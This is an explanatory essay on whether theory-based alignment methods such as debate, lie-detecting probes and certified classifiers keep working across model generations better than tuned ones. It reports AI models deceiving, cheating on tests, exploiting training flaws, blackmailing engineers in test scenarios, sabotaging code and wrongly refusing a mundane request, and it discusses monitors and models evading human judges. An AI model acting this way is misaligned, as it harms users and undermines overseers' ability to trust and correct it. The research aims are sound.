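# Whether theoretically grounded alignment methods age better than empirically tuned ones

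## What is being compared, and what it means for a method to age

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. An alignment method is any procedure that helps with this, either by shaping a system's behaviour or by checking it. Some methods are training procedures, such as fine-tuning a chatbot on examples of good conduct. Others are tests or monitors, such as a detector that reads a model's internal signals and flags likely lies. Researchers develop these methods on existing models and often hope to use them on future ones.

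New models arrive every few months with changes to their design, data or training, and a method that worked on the last one may not work on the next. Some researchers think that methods last longer when somebody can explain why they work. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, considers most methods at AI companies reactive, meaning that they work but without "principled insight into if or when they will fail". Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more impressed by what trial and error has achieved. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that simple interventions, mostly new training data, reduced one serious fault in Claude models to essentially zero. Leike also warns that many current approaches will not work the same way once people can no longer follow what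 the models are doing.

A theoretically grounded method comes with an explanation of why it works and under which assumptions. An empirically tuned method is one whose data, settings or design somebody adjusted until it scored well in tests, whether or not anyone could explain why.

### How a current model is made, and which parts change

A large language model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a fragment of text) across an enormous collection of writing. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that it used more than 32 trillion tokens. The resulting network can continue almost any text, but it is not yet an assistant. Everything done to turn it into one is called post-training.

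Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates sample answers, followed by training on preferences. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second network (a reward model) to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic still lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model.

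Reinforcement learning also works without human opinions when a computer can check the result, as with a sum with a known answer or a program with tests to pass. OpenAI uses it to teach its reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The newest large part of training is agentic work, in which the model uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes each agentic training task as a problem, an environment to work in and a system to verify the outcome. Teams of AI agents build these tasks, attempt them and repair the faulty ones.

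Any of these parts can change from one model generation to the next. Most language models, for example, carry information from layer to layer in a single running vector, the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4, released in June 2026, changed this architecture to run four vectors side by side, with each layer reading a weighted mixture of them. Many lie detectors take their readings from the residual stream, so anyone moving one to the new design would have to decide whether to read one vector, all four or the mixture.

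In the same release, DeepSeek stopped finishing its models with a mixed stage of reinforcement learning and used on-policy distillation instead. The company first trains separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trains a single model to match the specialists' output on text that the single model has generated. DeepSeek also dropped the conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single number. For tasks that a computer cannot easily check, the model itself now judges answers against a written rubric.

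Changes in data are harder to see from outside. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, has another new architecture, which splits its 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder, but its post-training uses no new algorithm. DeepSeek attributes essentially all the post-training gains to larger, more varied and more checkable tasks. Two generations of a model can therefore have the same published training method but be trained on almost entirely different tasks.

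### Four grades of grounding

People use "theoretically grounded" for anything from a proof to a hunch, so it helps to distinguish four grades.

The highest level of theoretical grounding is a theorem that proves a method achieves a specified result under stated assumptions. Debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides, has this kind of backing. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proves that a judge with modest computing time can settle a very large class of problems, provided that both debaters play optimally. Stating this condition is useful because later users can check whether it holds. Some assumptions also do less damage than others when they fail. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the theorem covers problems that break down into subproblems in a stable way, which means roughly that small errors about the parts do not change the overall answer.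 Where stability fails, the protocol may reject some true claims, but it does not start accepting false ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol for exactly the same class of problems, so it still relies on the stability assumption.

A tested causal explanation is weaker. It rests on changing the supposed cause and checking whether the effect changes too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for why Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios: the safety training was accidentally rewarding such behaviour, training for other skills had spilled over badly, or the safety training had a gap and the model was falling back on habits from pretraining. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, with no other change, reduced the misbehaviour, and later reinforcement learning did not bring it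 back. Both results supported the third explanation. Such an explanation guarantees nothing about the next model, but it suggests looking for trouble wherever that model's work has moved beyond what the safety data cover.

Derivations and motivating stories lead to a design and make it plausible, although nobody has verified the crucial step. Lie-detecting probes are an example. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, and these probes assume that a model that lies probably represents internally that it is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, consider this intuition strong, and it may well be right. But it leaves open where the representation sits, what form it takes and whether further training could move or erase it.

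The least grounded methods have no theoretical account at all. DeepSeek-V4 is an unusually candid example from outside alignment. During its training, DeepSeek's engineers met sudden spikes in the error rate and found two fixes that worked, one of which uses slightly out-of-date parameters to choose which parts of the network to activate. DeepSeek published both fixes and left it to others to explain why they work. In alignment, Kutasov and colleagues likewise admit that they do not fully understand why a model learns more from documents about Claude's principles than from the same content in the form of a chat.

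The grade depends on how a method is used as well as on the method itself. Resolution considers asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training protocol becomes acceptably safe as training time and data grow. It notes that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and suggests that they could provide some confidence even where their hypotheses "don't strictly hold". That is reasonable, but a theorem used this way drops two grades, to a derivation, because it gives a well-argued reason for optimism about the system rather than a guarantee. Debate between trained neural networks is in this position, since nobody has proved that training produces optimal debaters. For most purposes, "theoretically grounded" should mean that a method falls in the top two grades for the use at hand. A motivating story qualifies only to the extent that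 it names conditions someone could check.

### Tuning is a separate axis

How well people understand a method is a separate question from how much they have tuned it. Certified image classifiers are the clearest example. They are not strictly alignment methods, but they belong to a field where proofs and rules of thumb have competed for years on the same task. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that runs any image classifier on many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most frequent answer. The paper proves that no attacker can change this answer by altering the picture by less than a computable amount, and the proof needs no assumptions about the network inside the classifier.

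Someone still has to choose how much noise to add, and the best level depends on the size of the alterations. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues did best against small alterations with a noise level of 0.25, certifying the correct answer for 49% of pictures. Against alterations six times as large, the best level was 1.00, and they could certify only 12%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that smoothed classifiers also tend to perform poorly when the underlying network cannot cope with noise, and that researchers have devised a series of training schemes to fix this.

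Some of this tuning optimised the wrong number, and the theorem, though true, offered no protection against that. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) showed that existing training schemes had raised the score the field used to track its progress while consistently making classifiers less robust on hard pictures. Sun, Mao and colleagues also matched and even beat the best published score on one benchmark with tricks such as throwing the hard pictures away.

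Probes and safety data are heavily tuned as well, with less theory behind them. Cooney and colleagues searched over layers, classifier types and other settings, and trained a fresh probe for every model they studied. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their data. Transcripts in which the model merely behaved well cut the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%, and those in which it also reasoned about its values cut it to about 3%. Debate is at the theoretical end because its rules come from a proof, although anyone who trains debaters still has settings to tune.

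| Method | Grounding | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Theorem for optimal debaters, a derivation for trained networks | Light in the rules themselves |
| Certified image classifiers | Theorem, with no assumption about the network | Heavy: noise level, training of the network |
| Lie-detecting probes | Motivating story | Heavy: layer, classifier and settings for each model |
| Safety fine-tuning data | Causal explanation, tested in part | Heavy: many variants of the data |

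Tuning appears in three of the four rows, so it makes more sense to compare methods people trust because of a theoretical account of why they work with methods people trust because of a score than to compare theory with tuning. The comparison is still lopsided, because a method that hardly anyone uses has had few chances to fail, and Resolution concedes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how frontier developers build models.

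### Three ways of ageing, and one thing that is not ageing

A method ages when changes in models or their training make it ineffective or inapplicable, or invalidate the evidence for it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines a technique's failure modes as the conditions in which it has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Every method has failure modes from the start, and much of ageing consists of models reaching those conditions for the first time.

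Sometimes the component that a method relied on is gone. A team that had discouraged flattery by penalizing it in the reward model, for example, would have found no such model to adjust in the post-training of DeepSeek-V4. The wider residual stream is a milder case, since the component still exists but in a form the method was not built for. This kind of failure is at least hard to miss. Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, such as debate, are less exposed to it than methods that work on the model's internals.

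In other cases the method still runs but its effect shrinks. Before Claude 4, the great majority of Anthropic's basic safety data was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this was enough when people mostly chatted with models, but not once models began to act as agents. A developer who tested only in chat might have seen no sign of trouble. That would be a silent failure, in which a method stops working and the available tests do not show it.

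Finally, the evidence may no longer cover the new model. The method may still work as well as ever, but the earlier results can't show that it does. Anthropic runs its risk evaluations afresh on each new model, usually on several snapshots from the training process. For Claude Opus 5, however, it skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants on biological risks, reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 was already the stronger model in that area. That may be a sound judgement, but it relies on old evidence applying to a new model, and it can be hard to tell how far it does. Recent Claude models score close to zero on the blackmail test, but that result could not have ruled out other kinds of failure. A year after the test first appeared, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging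 code and assisting fraud.

All three differ from a method that never worked. Measuring again, properly, on the old model tells them apart, because a method that fails there too has not aged. Cohen and colleagues recall that most early heuristic defences for image classifiers later fell to stronger attacks. The classifiers had not changed, so the defences had been weak from the start and the first attacks were not strong enough to show it. Similarly, a well-known lie-detecting probe was first reported to catch at least 96% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work without a new model, found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

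Problems with theory-led methods can also be discovered late. Two years after the original theorem on debate, researchers found that a dishonest debater can produce arguments whose flaw the opponent cannot feasibly locate. The theorem still held because optimal debaters could locate the flaw, but the gap between optimal and feasible play had existed from the start.

A method can also score badly on a new model because the test is flawed. Researchers often test lie detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. If a model has come to believe something false, it isn't lying when it says so, and a detector that doesn't flag the statement is correct.

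### Retained effect and the cost of recovery

Two measures make ageing easier to compare across methods. Retained effect is the share of a method's original benefit that remains on a new model before anyone retunes the method. Recovery effort is how much work it takes to get the lost benefit back.

Suppose a fault appears in 20% of test runs on an old model, and a method reduces this to 2%, a cut of 90%. A new model also shows the fault in 20% of runs without the method, but there the method only reduces it to 14%, a cut of 30%. The method has retained 30/90, or a third, of its effect. An engineer then spends a week retuning it on the new model and gets the fault down to 3%, a cut of 85%, which restores about 94% of the original effect. Recovery took one week of work, plus whatever computing time and data the engineer used.

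In general, if *u* is the rate of the fault without the method and *m* the rate with it:

retained effect = (1 − *m*/*u* on the new model) ÷ (1 − *m*/*u* on the old model)

The rate without the method also has to be measured on the new model. Suppose the new model shows the fault in 4% of runs without the method and 2% with it. The method would then cut the fault by half, where it used to cut it by nine tenths, and the rest of the improvement would come from the model. The final rate alone wouldn't show this, because it was also 2% on the old model. This baseline is easy to get for a monitor, which can be switched off, but for training data it means training another model without the data. Kutasov and colleagues did this with smaller Claude models, but it would be expensive at full scale.

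The natural way to measure a detector is by how much better it does than guessing. Researchers often use AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cooney and colleagues' best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on seven types of model trained to conceal something. Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reported a median of 0.94 on the same seven types, for a probe trained on 163,016 transcripts. The set-ups differ (for example, the earlier figure averages over two underlying models), so the whole gap can't be attributed to the extra data. Still, the result suggests that restoring a detector's performance can require a lot of new data and someone with the time to assemble it.

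Recovery is also easy to overstate. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios much like those in the blackmail test lowered the score on that test without improving the results of separate audits. The 3% in the invented example would therefore count as recovery only if it came from a test the engineer had not tuned against.

Neither measure applies neatly in every case. When a component has disappeared, retained effect is zero and recovery means redesign. When the evidence has lapsed, retained effect is unknown, and recovery starts with a new round of testing, even if nothing needed fixing. A guarantee should be measured by how much it still delivers. The smoothing theorem would hold for any new image classifier, but the share of images it could certify might rise or fall sharply.

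### Methods kept for an emergency

How much weight each measure deserves depends on when someone will need the method. Before an ordinary release, a developer has the new model in-house and can look for faults and retune whatever has weakened. A method that loses two thirds of its effect with each generation is then a tolerable nuisance if a week's work restores it.

Methods kept ready for use after a serious incident may have to work without retuning. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that there is extensive work on preventing a loss of control and very little on how to respond to one. The framework proposes automated circuit-breakers for accidental cases and graduated escalation for cases where the system works against its operators. These measures would have to be ready beforehand, and their designers will probably have tested them on models older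 than the one that causes the incident. Anthropic has described a procedure it calls Bumpers, under which it keeps monitoring a model after release and returns to the repair stage if substantial warning signs appear. That works if there is time for repairs. If there isn't, a method has only the effect it retains without retuning, and recovery is measured by how long people must restrict the system or do without it.

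Methods kept in storage are also the most likely to fail silently, because they don't produce the regular results that might reveal a decline in a monitor used daily. Their owners can test them on every new model, which costs money each time, or use an explanation of why they work to judge whether they still should.

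## The argument that a method with an explanation survives change

The case for theoretically grounded methods starts from a simple idea about causes. Anyone who knows why a method works also knows what it needs, and can look for methods whose needs the next model will still meet. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A method fails on a new model only if something it depended on has changed.
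2. An account of why the method works identifies the things it depends on.
3. Those things are more stable than the incidental features of a model that tuning exploits.
4. The account is true and complete.

If all four premises are true, a theoretically grounded method should keep more of its effect across model generations than an empirically tuned one. The fourth is false whenever a method works for a reason its designers did not have in mind. Even a true and complete explanation would not settle the matter, because the other premises could still be false.

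The premise that a method fails only when something it depended on changes is nearly a truism, since the same causes have the same effects. The only real exception is luck, because a method that scored well by chance may score worse next time even if nothing relevant has changed. But "something it depended on" has to cover a lot. Anthropic's older safety data depended on people using Claude mainly for chat, which is a fact about customers and products. A method can also depend on something being absent. A behavioural test is informative only as long as the model doesn't recognise it as a test and act differently. Jan Leike mentions in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. Few people would have thought to list the absence of that dataset among the conditions for a valid result, and the premise is useful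 only to someone who knows what those conditions are.

### What an account can predict

A doctor who wants to rely on a trial from another city has the same problem, and statisticians have worked out that version exactly. In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures how well a treatment works in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles won't apply to them. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, however, the New York result follows from a transport formula:

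P*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group, and the sum runs over all age groups. The expression do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment rather than just observe who takes it. The asterisk marks the new population. The formula averages the trial's success rates for each age group, weighting each rate by that group's share of New York's population.

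In the case of alignment, the cities correspond to two model generations, and age corresponds to the length of a task. Suppose a method prevents a certain fault on 90% of the short tasks where it would otherwise occur, and on 40% of the long ones. On the old model, 80% of these tasks are short, so the method succeeds 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the time. People give the new model longer work, and only 20% of its tasks are short. If the method does as well as before on tasks of each length, it now succeeds 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of the time.

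An engineer who had only the overall figure would have expected 80% again. One who knew that task length mattered could have predicted the 50% from a forecast of the new model's workload. Such a prediction is valuable because it lets a developer tune the method on long tasks before release, or confine it to short ones, which reduces the damage and speeds up recovery. But the method retains 62.5% of its effect whether or not anyone predicted the drop, so it has aged just as much in either case.

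The calculation also needs the right variable. In a variation on the example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that the researchers record people's language skills instead of their age. Language skills do not affect how the treatment works, but they are correlated with age, so the trial's results still differ by skill level. Reweighting those results for New York can then give the wrong answer.

Something similar could easily happen with task length. Suppose that length is irrelevant, and that the method always works when the model has no software tools and never works when it has them. If the old model used tools on 10% of short tasks and 60% of long ones, the success rates are exactly 90% and 40%, as before. If the new model uses tools on half of its short tasks and 90% of its long ones, the method succeeds on only 18% of all tasks, not the 50% the formula predicted. Alternatively, the new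 model may take longer over the same kinds of work and still use tools on a fifth of tasks, as the old one did. The success rate then stays at 80% instead of falling as predicted. An engineer who had not recorded tool use could not have told from the old results which outcome to expect.

Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that carrying a result over from one population to another takes causal knowledge as well as statistics. They draw a diagram of what affects what and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. If a researcher marked every mechanism out of caution, nothing learned from the first population would carry over to the second. They also observe that researchers would rather list threats to their conclusions than state their assumptions, because explicit assumptions invite criticism. That criticism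 is useful for an alignment method. Debate's stability assumption, for instance, gives a sceptic a specific claim to dispute.

People can also change a variable by starting to rely on it. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies rush to sell substances that lower it, and its relation to the original treatment is no longer what the trial measured. Safety scores can become uninformative in the same way, as the blackmail score did when researchers trained on scenarios close to the test.

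Most of this does not require a grand theory. An engineer can discover that task length matters by sorting test results, and can provide a table of success rates by length, language and subject for a purely tuned method. An explanation of why the method works helps the engineer decide what to put in the table. It is most useful for conditions that no existing model has encountered, because there are no test results for them.

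### The same argument in economics

The premise about stability, that the causes in a theory outlast the patterns in the data, is the most doubtful of the three. It is hard to test on AI models because their history is short. Economists have argued about almost the same question for half a century, and they have data from before and after large policy changes.

In the early 1970s many economic forecasts came from equations fitted to past data. An equation might use inflation in recent quarters to estimate how much inflation people expected. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected that such an equation holds only under the policy that produced the data, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. If a central bank has long tolerated inflation, people learn that high inflation tends to last. When the bank begins to fight it, people who notice will revise their expectations, and the old equation's estimates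 will be wrong. Economists proposed instead to model how households and firms make decisions, based on what they want, what limits them and how they form expectations. They called the numbers describing these things "deep" parameters because they were not supposed to change when policy did.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested this claim in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* They compared small models of the US economy, each with equations for inflation, demand and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In the statistical model, inflation and output depended on the past. In the theory-based model, they depended on what people expected to happen, and economists had derived the equations from the choices of households and firms. A third model kept the theory but added statistical terms to account for patterns in its errors.

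The main test was the Federal Reserve's change of operating procedures under Paul Volcker in October 1979. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted the models to data from before the change and compared the models' predictions with what happened up to 1997. They also tested whether the equations for inflation and demand had shifted at known changes of policy. A low p-value in this test means that an estimated shift this large would be unlikely if the equations had stayed the same.

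| Model | Correlation of predicted and actual inflation after the change | Same for the output gap | p-values in the stability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.19 to 0.66 |
| Theory-based | −0.90 | 0.18 | Below 0.0000001 |
| Theory-based with added error terms | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.0015 to 0.049 |

The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without strain. On these tests, the statistical model, the kind Lucas had warned about, was the only one without clear signs of instability. But when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a shift, they found evidence of one in the statistical model too, with a p-value of 0.019. The case against the third model is also weaker than the table suggests, because correcting for the limited data raised its lowest p-value to 0.11.

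They give two reasons why a theory-based model can be unstable: it may misdescribe what people want and what limits them, or it may misdescribe how they form expectations. In both cases the theory is wrong, so a defender of theory can fairly say that the stability premise survives. But that reply would not have been much help to a forecaster in 1979, who could not tell a deep parameter from one that was only called deep. Hurtado writes in *DSGE models and the Lucas critique* that researchers have established that errors in specifying later theory-based models also make their parameters shift after policy changes.

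Estrella and Fuhrer also explain how the statistical equations could have lasted. The changes in policy may have been too small to matter much. Or people may have formed their expectations by looking at past inflation, in which case the equations described the actual mechanism even though nobody had derived them from theory. Tuned alignment methods could be stable for either reason.

Theory has done better in economics. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares two economic theories of risk with two machine learning algorithms that contained no economics. Each method predicted the guaranteed sum of money that people would consider as good as a given lottery. When trained and tested on data from the same group of people, the algorithms were slightly better for most groups. The researchers then trained the methods on some groups and tested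 them on others. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods had achieved when fitted directly to the new group, so a score near 1 is about as good as possible.

For one of the theories, cumulative prospect theory, the 5th and 95th percentiles of this score were 1.02 and 2.62. For a random forest, a standard machine learning algorithm, they were 1.02 and 6.42. The two transferred equally well at their best, but the theory's bad cases were much less bad. That kind of advantage would matter most for a method that somebody has to use in an emergency without retuning it.

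The advantage disappeared when Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had faced the same lotteries. The algorithms had trouble with unfamiliar lotteries, but not particularly with new people facing familiar ones. An explanation may therefore help more when a new model gets unfamiliar tasks than when it responds differently to familiar ones. Both can happen when one AI model replaces another.

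The economic results differ partly because some of the theories were better than others to begin with. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a theory's completeness, the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that the theory achieves. If a naive guess is off by 10 on average, the best possible prediction by 4 and the theory by 5, its completeness is (10 − 5)/(10 − 4), or about 83%. Liang reports that economic theories are nearly complete for several simple kinds of lottery. By contrast, the theory-based equations that Estrella and Fuhrer tested explained none of the variation in inflation and output by one rough measure, while the statistical equations explained 81% and 90%.

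This suggests that alignment researchers could check, before a new model exists, whether an explanation of a method accounts for most of the pattern in where the method works and fails on current models. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust what it implies about the next model. The lottery results are mildly encouraging for explanations that pass this check, although they come from one kind of experiment with people.

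### Lasting without an explanation

An account that identifies stable causes probably has to leave a lot out. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution and one of the inventors of debate, made this point in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that people can have a theory of steel beams without a theory of what goes on inside the atoms. Irving hopes that a theory of alignment could likewise treat an AI system as a fast reasoner with a large stock of rules of thumb, whatever kind of network it runs on. A change from one residual stream to four would then not affect the theory. Debate already comes close, because its theorem is about how much the judge and the debaters can compute. But Irving concedes that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that any current scalable oversight method would keep working for much stronger systems.

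The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that human insight lasts. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems, made early gains and then got stuck. More general methods overtook them by using more computation as it got cheaper. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use the special structure of the game, but massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

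Sutton's lesson counts against alignment methods that build in a researcher's picture of how a model thinks, as a lie-detecting probe does to some extent. It is more favorable to debate, which in principle can use extra computation to produce stronger arguments on both sides. Sutton's essay also argues that search and learning last because they depend on computation, which keeps growing. This is itself the kind of explanation the four-premise argument requires, and its single dependency is changing in a helpful direction.

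Alignment also differs from Sutton's examples. Chess programmers could see which programs won, so they did not need to know in advance which approach would last. Alignment researchers often have no score they trust as much. They may also be unable to wait for the better approach to emerge if a failure in the meantime would do serious harm.

Some empirical findings have lasted very well with little theory behind them. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a neural network give the wrong answer. Networks have changed greatly since then, first through pretraining and later through the ability to learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, but they still have this weakness, and training them on such inputs is still the main partial remedy. From about 2016 researchers also found that pretrained networks needed fewer labelled examples to learn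 a new task, and that more and better pretraining reduced the number further, until a handful was often enough.

Findings in biology have carried over to even more distant cases. In the mid-twentieth century, a circle of biologists known as the phage group studied viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues thought these viruses were too simple to reveal much about higher organisms. The group's work led to restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular places and became the basis of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod later studied how a gut bacterium switches on the genes for digesting milk sugar, and the principles of gene regulation from this work turned out to apply far beyond bacteria.

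Such findings generalise because of some mechanism, but people often discover it only afterwards. A tuned method may therefore have a basis as deep as any theorem's. The comparison with biology is somewhat too favourable to AI research, because all life shares an ancestry and the phage group already knew a good deal about the complex organisms it hoped to explain, whereas nobody has yet observed the models that alignment researchers most want to know about. Still, these cases show that a method can last without an explanation, although its users have no good way to tell beforehand whether it will.

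### Whether the next model will be like the last

One way to judge whether a method will work on the next model is its track record. If it has worked on eight successive models, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that it will work on the ninth at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. The rule assumes that nobody knew anything about the success rate at the start and that each model is like a random draw from the same pool. Andrews and colleagues prove a more careful result of this kind. If groups of people are independent draws from a common source, results on past groups yield a range that will contain the error on a new group with whatever probability the researcher chooses. This result doesn't require a theory of why the predictions work.

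Real model generations give less evidence than eight independent draws would, because they often share a developer, training data and much of their design. If engineers retuned the method each time, the record is evidence that they can repair it, but little evidence of how it would do without them. Irving and Leike disagree on the main question, which is whether the next model comes from the same population as the earlier ones at all.

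Irving thinks current alignment methods will stop working at some point. The existing evidence comes from models that people could supervise, and Irving expects some kind of abrupt shift as models pass human level. In Irving's example, a Go program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. A model that trains against human judgement could similarly learn what satisfies its judges once it is good enough to get around them. On this view, current methods depend partly on the supervisor's strength relative to the model, which falls with every improvement in the model's capability.

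Irving also distrusts generalisation because of an experience with Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind was developing around 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. Then the team trained it to write poetry as well. Sparrow still avoided racism when it answered questions, but it readily wrote viciously racist poems. In terms of the transport formula, the developers knew the success rate for questions but not for poems, and they could not infer the second from the first.

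The interviewer objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that a more capable one would surely apply a rule against racism to poems. Irving accepted that generalisation may improve with capability, but replied that a recent Claude model had refused a mundane question about a rental contract as if it were a cyberattack. Neither case proves much alone. The Sparrow failure is also partly reassuring, because anyone who read the poems could see it, and Irving says the usual remedy is to change the data or the algorithm. It illustrates how a method can fail on a new kind of task, but not how a failure could go undetected.

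Leike is more hopeful about the transition. Based on how much research Claude models were already doing in January 2026, Leike expected them to become human-level alignment researchers through a series of small improvements, so that developers could update their safeguards along the way. Leike had been more worried a year earlier, when several models began to deceive and to cheat on tests as reinforcement learning became a larger part of training. Leike wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about the danger, but says it aged badly because simple fixes worked.

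Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes others with similar views, including Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because further speculative alignment work seemed pointless. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because new models need a great deal of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly, which makes it unlikely that any single model will gain a decisive advantage. If this is right, alignment methods only need to last until the next round of repairs.

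Irving's reply is that repair works better for capabilities than for alignment. DeepMind's Go program sometimes went wrong while training against itself, reaching an apparently superhuman rating and then losing to a person. The team noticed, changed something and tried again. A capability failure produces a weak model, which people eventually notice by using it, but an alignment failure in a very strong model might leave nobody able to try again. Irving imagines each kind of failure happening 20% of the time. A developer would lose one generation of models to the first kind, while the second could mean losing control of the world. Irving adds that companies have tried hard to stop models exploiting flaws in their training tasks, and that released models still do it. This is evidence that repair isn't easy in today's models, and no abrupt shift is needed to explain it.

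Irving's alternative is to get evidence about later models before they exist. Companies mostly do this by experimenting on their most advanced models. Researchers can also design small experiments around an obstacle they expect to meet later, or model a much stronger system mathematically and work out which methods would fail in it. The mathematical approach is the only one that doesn't use a current model to stand in for a future one, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions about the stronger system. Irving is not certain that this approach will succeed either, and presents it as a bet that the large companies are hardly making.

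Leike and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, agree more about what will go wrong than about when. Leike calls work on current models alignment "on easy mode". He expects that once people can't follow what models produce, improving a method will be like trying to raise a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Greenblatt told the publication Transformer that baseline scalable oversight had worked better than expected, but that much will start to break once models are far beyond human ability.

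A gradual transition may therefore help less than it seems. Developers can repair a method that has aged only if they can tell whether the repair worked, and even slow progress could bring them to a point where they can't. Leike plans to have trustworthy AI systems that do research by then, built while people can still follow their work. For anyone less sure of that plan, the strongest reason to want an explanation is that people can test it now, while they can still recognise a wrong answer.

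## Debate between AI systems, a method built on theory

Debate is the clearest test so far of whether theory helps an alignment method last. Its inventors derived it from a theorem in 2018, when language models could barely hold a conversation, and intended it for systems far more capable than the people judging them. Researchers have since found a serious gap in the theory and closed much of it. In 2026, several groups reported on training language models to debate.

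### The game and its theorem

In *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, describe a game for two AI agents. Both agents receive a question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent for winning. After training, people can ask the model for its answer without running a debate.

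The paper's example question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears just one of the many lines of argument that bear on the choice. The design assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater does best by giving an answer that will survive the strongest objection.

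To find out how much debate could help, Irving, Christiano and Amodei replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, this judge can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If one debater presents a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. It can settle still more if an opponent attacks the solution, and more again if the first debater replies. If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, optimal play lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

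Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose that Alice, as papers on debate call the first debater, claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob, the opponent, points to a wrong half, and Alice splits that half in two. They repeat this until a single number is left, which takes at most 20 rounds. The judge then checks whether that number is prime, so catching an error in a count over a million numbers takes only some addition and one easy test.

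To do this, Bob must know which half is wrong, which means counting primes. That is easy up to a million but infeasible for numbers hundreds of digits long. The theorem avoids the problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged this and called their use of complexity theory an analogy. They also doubted whether training would find optimal play and stay there. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer met any. The first to start lying again could then win.

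### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

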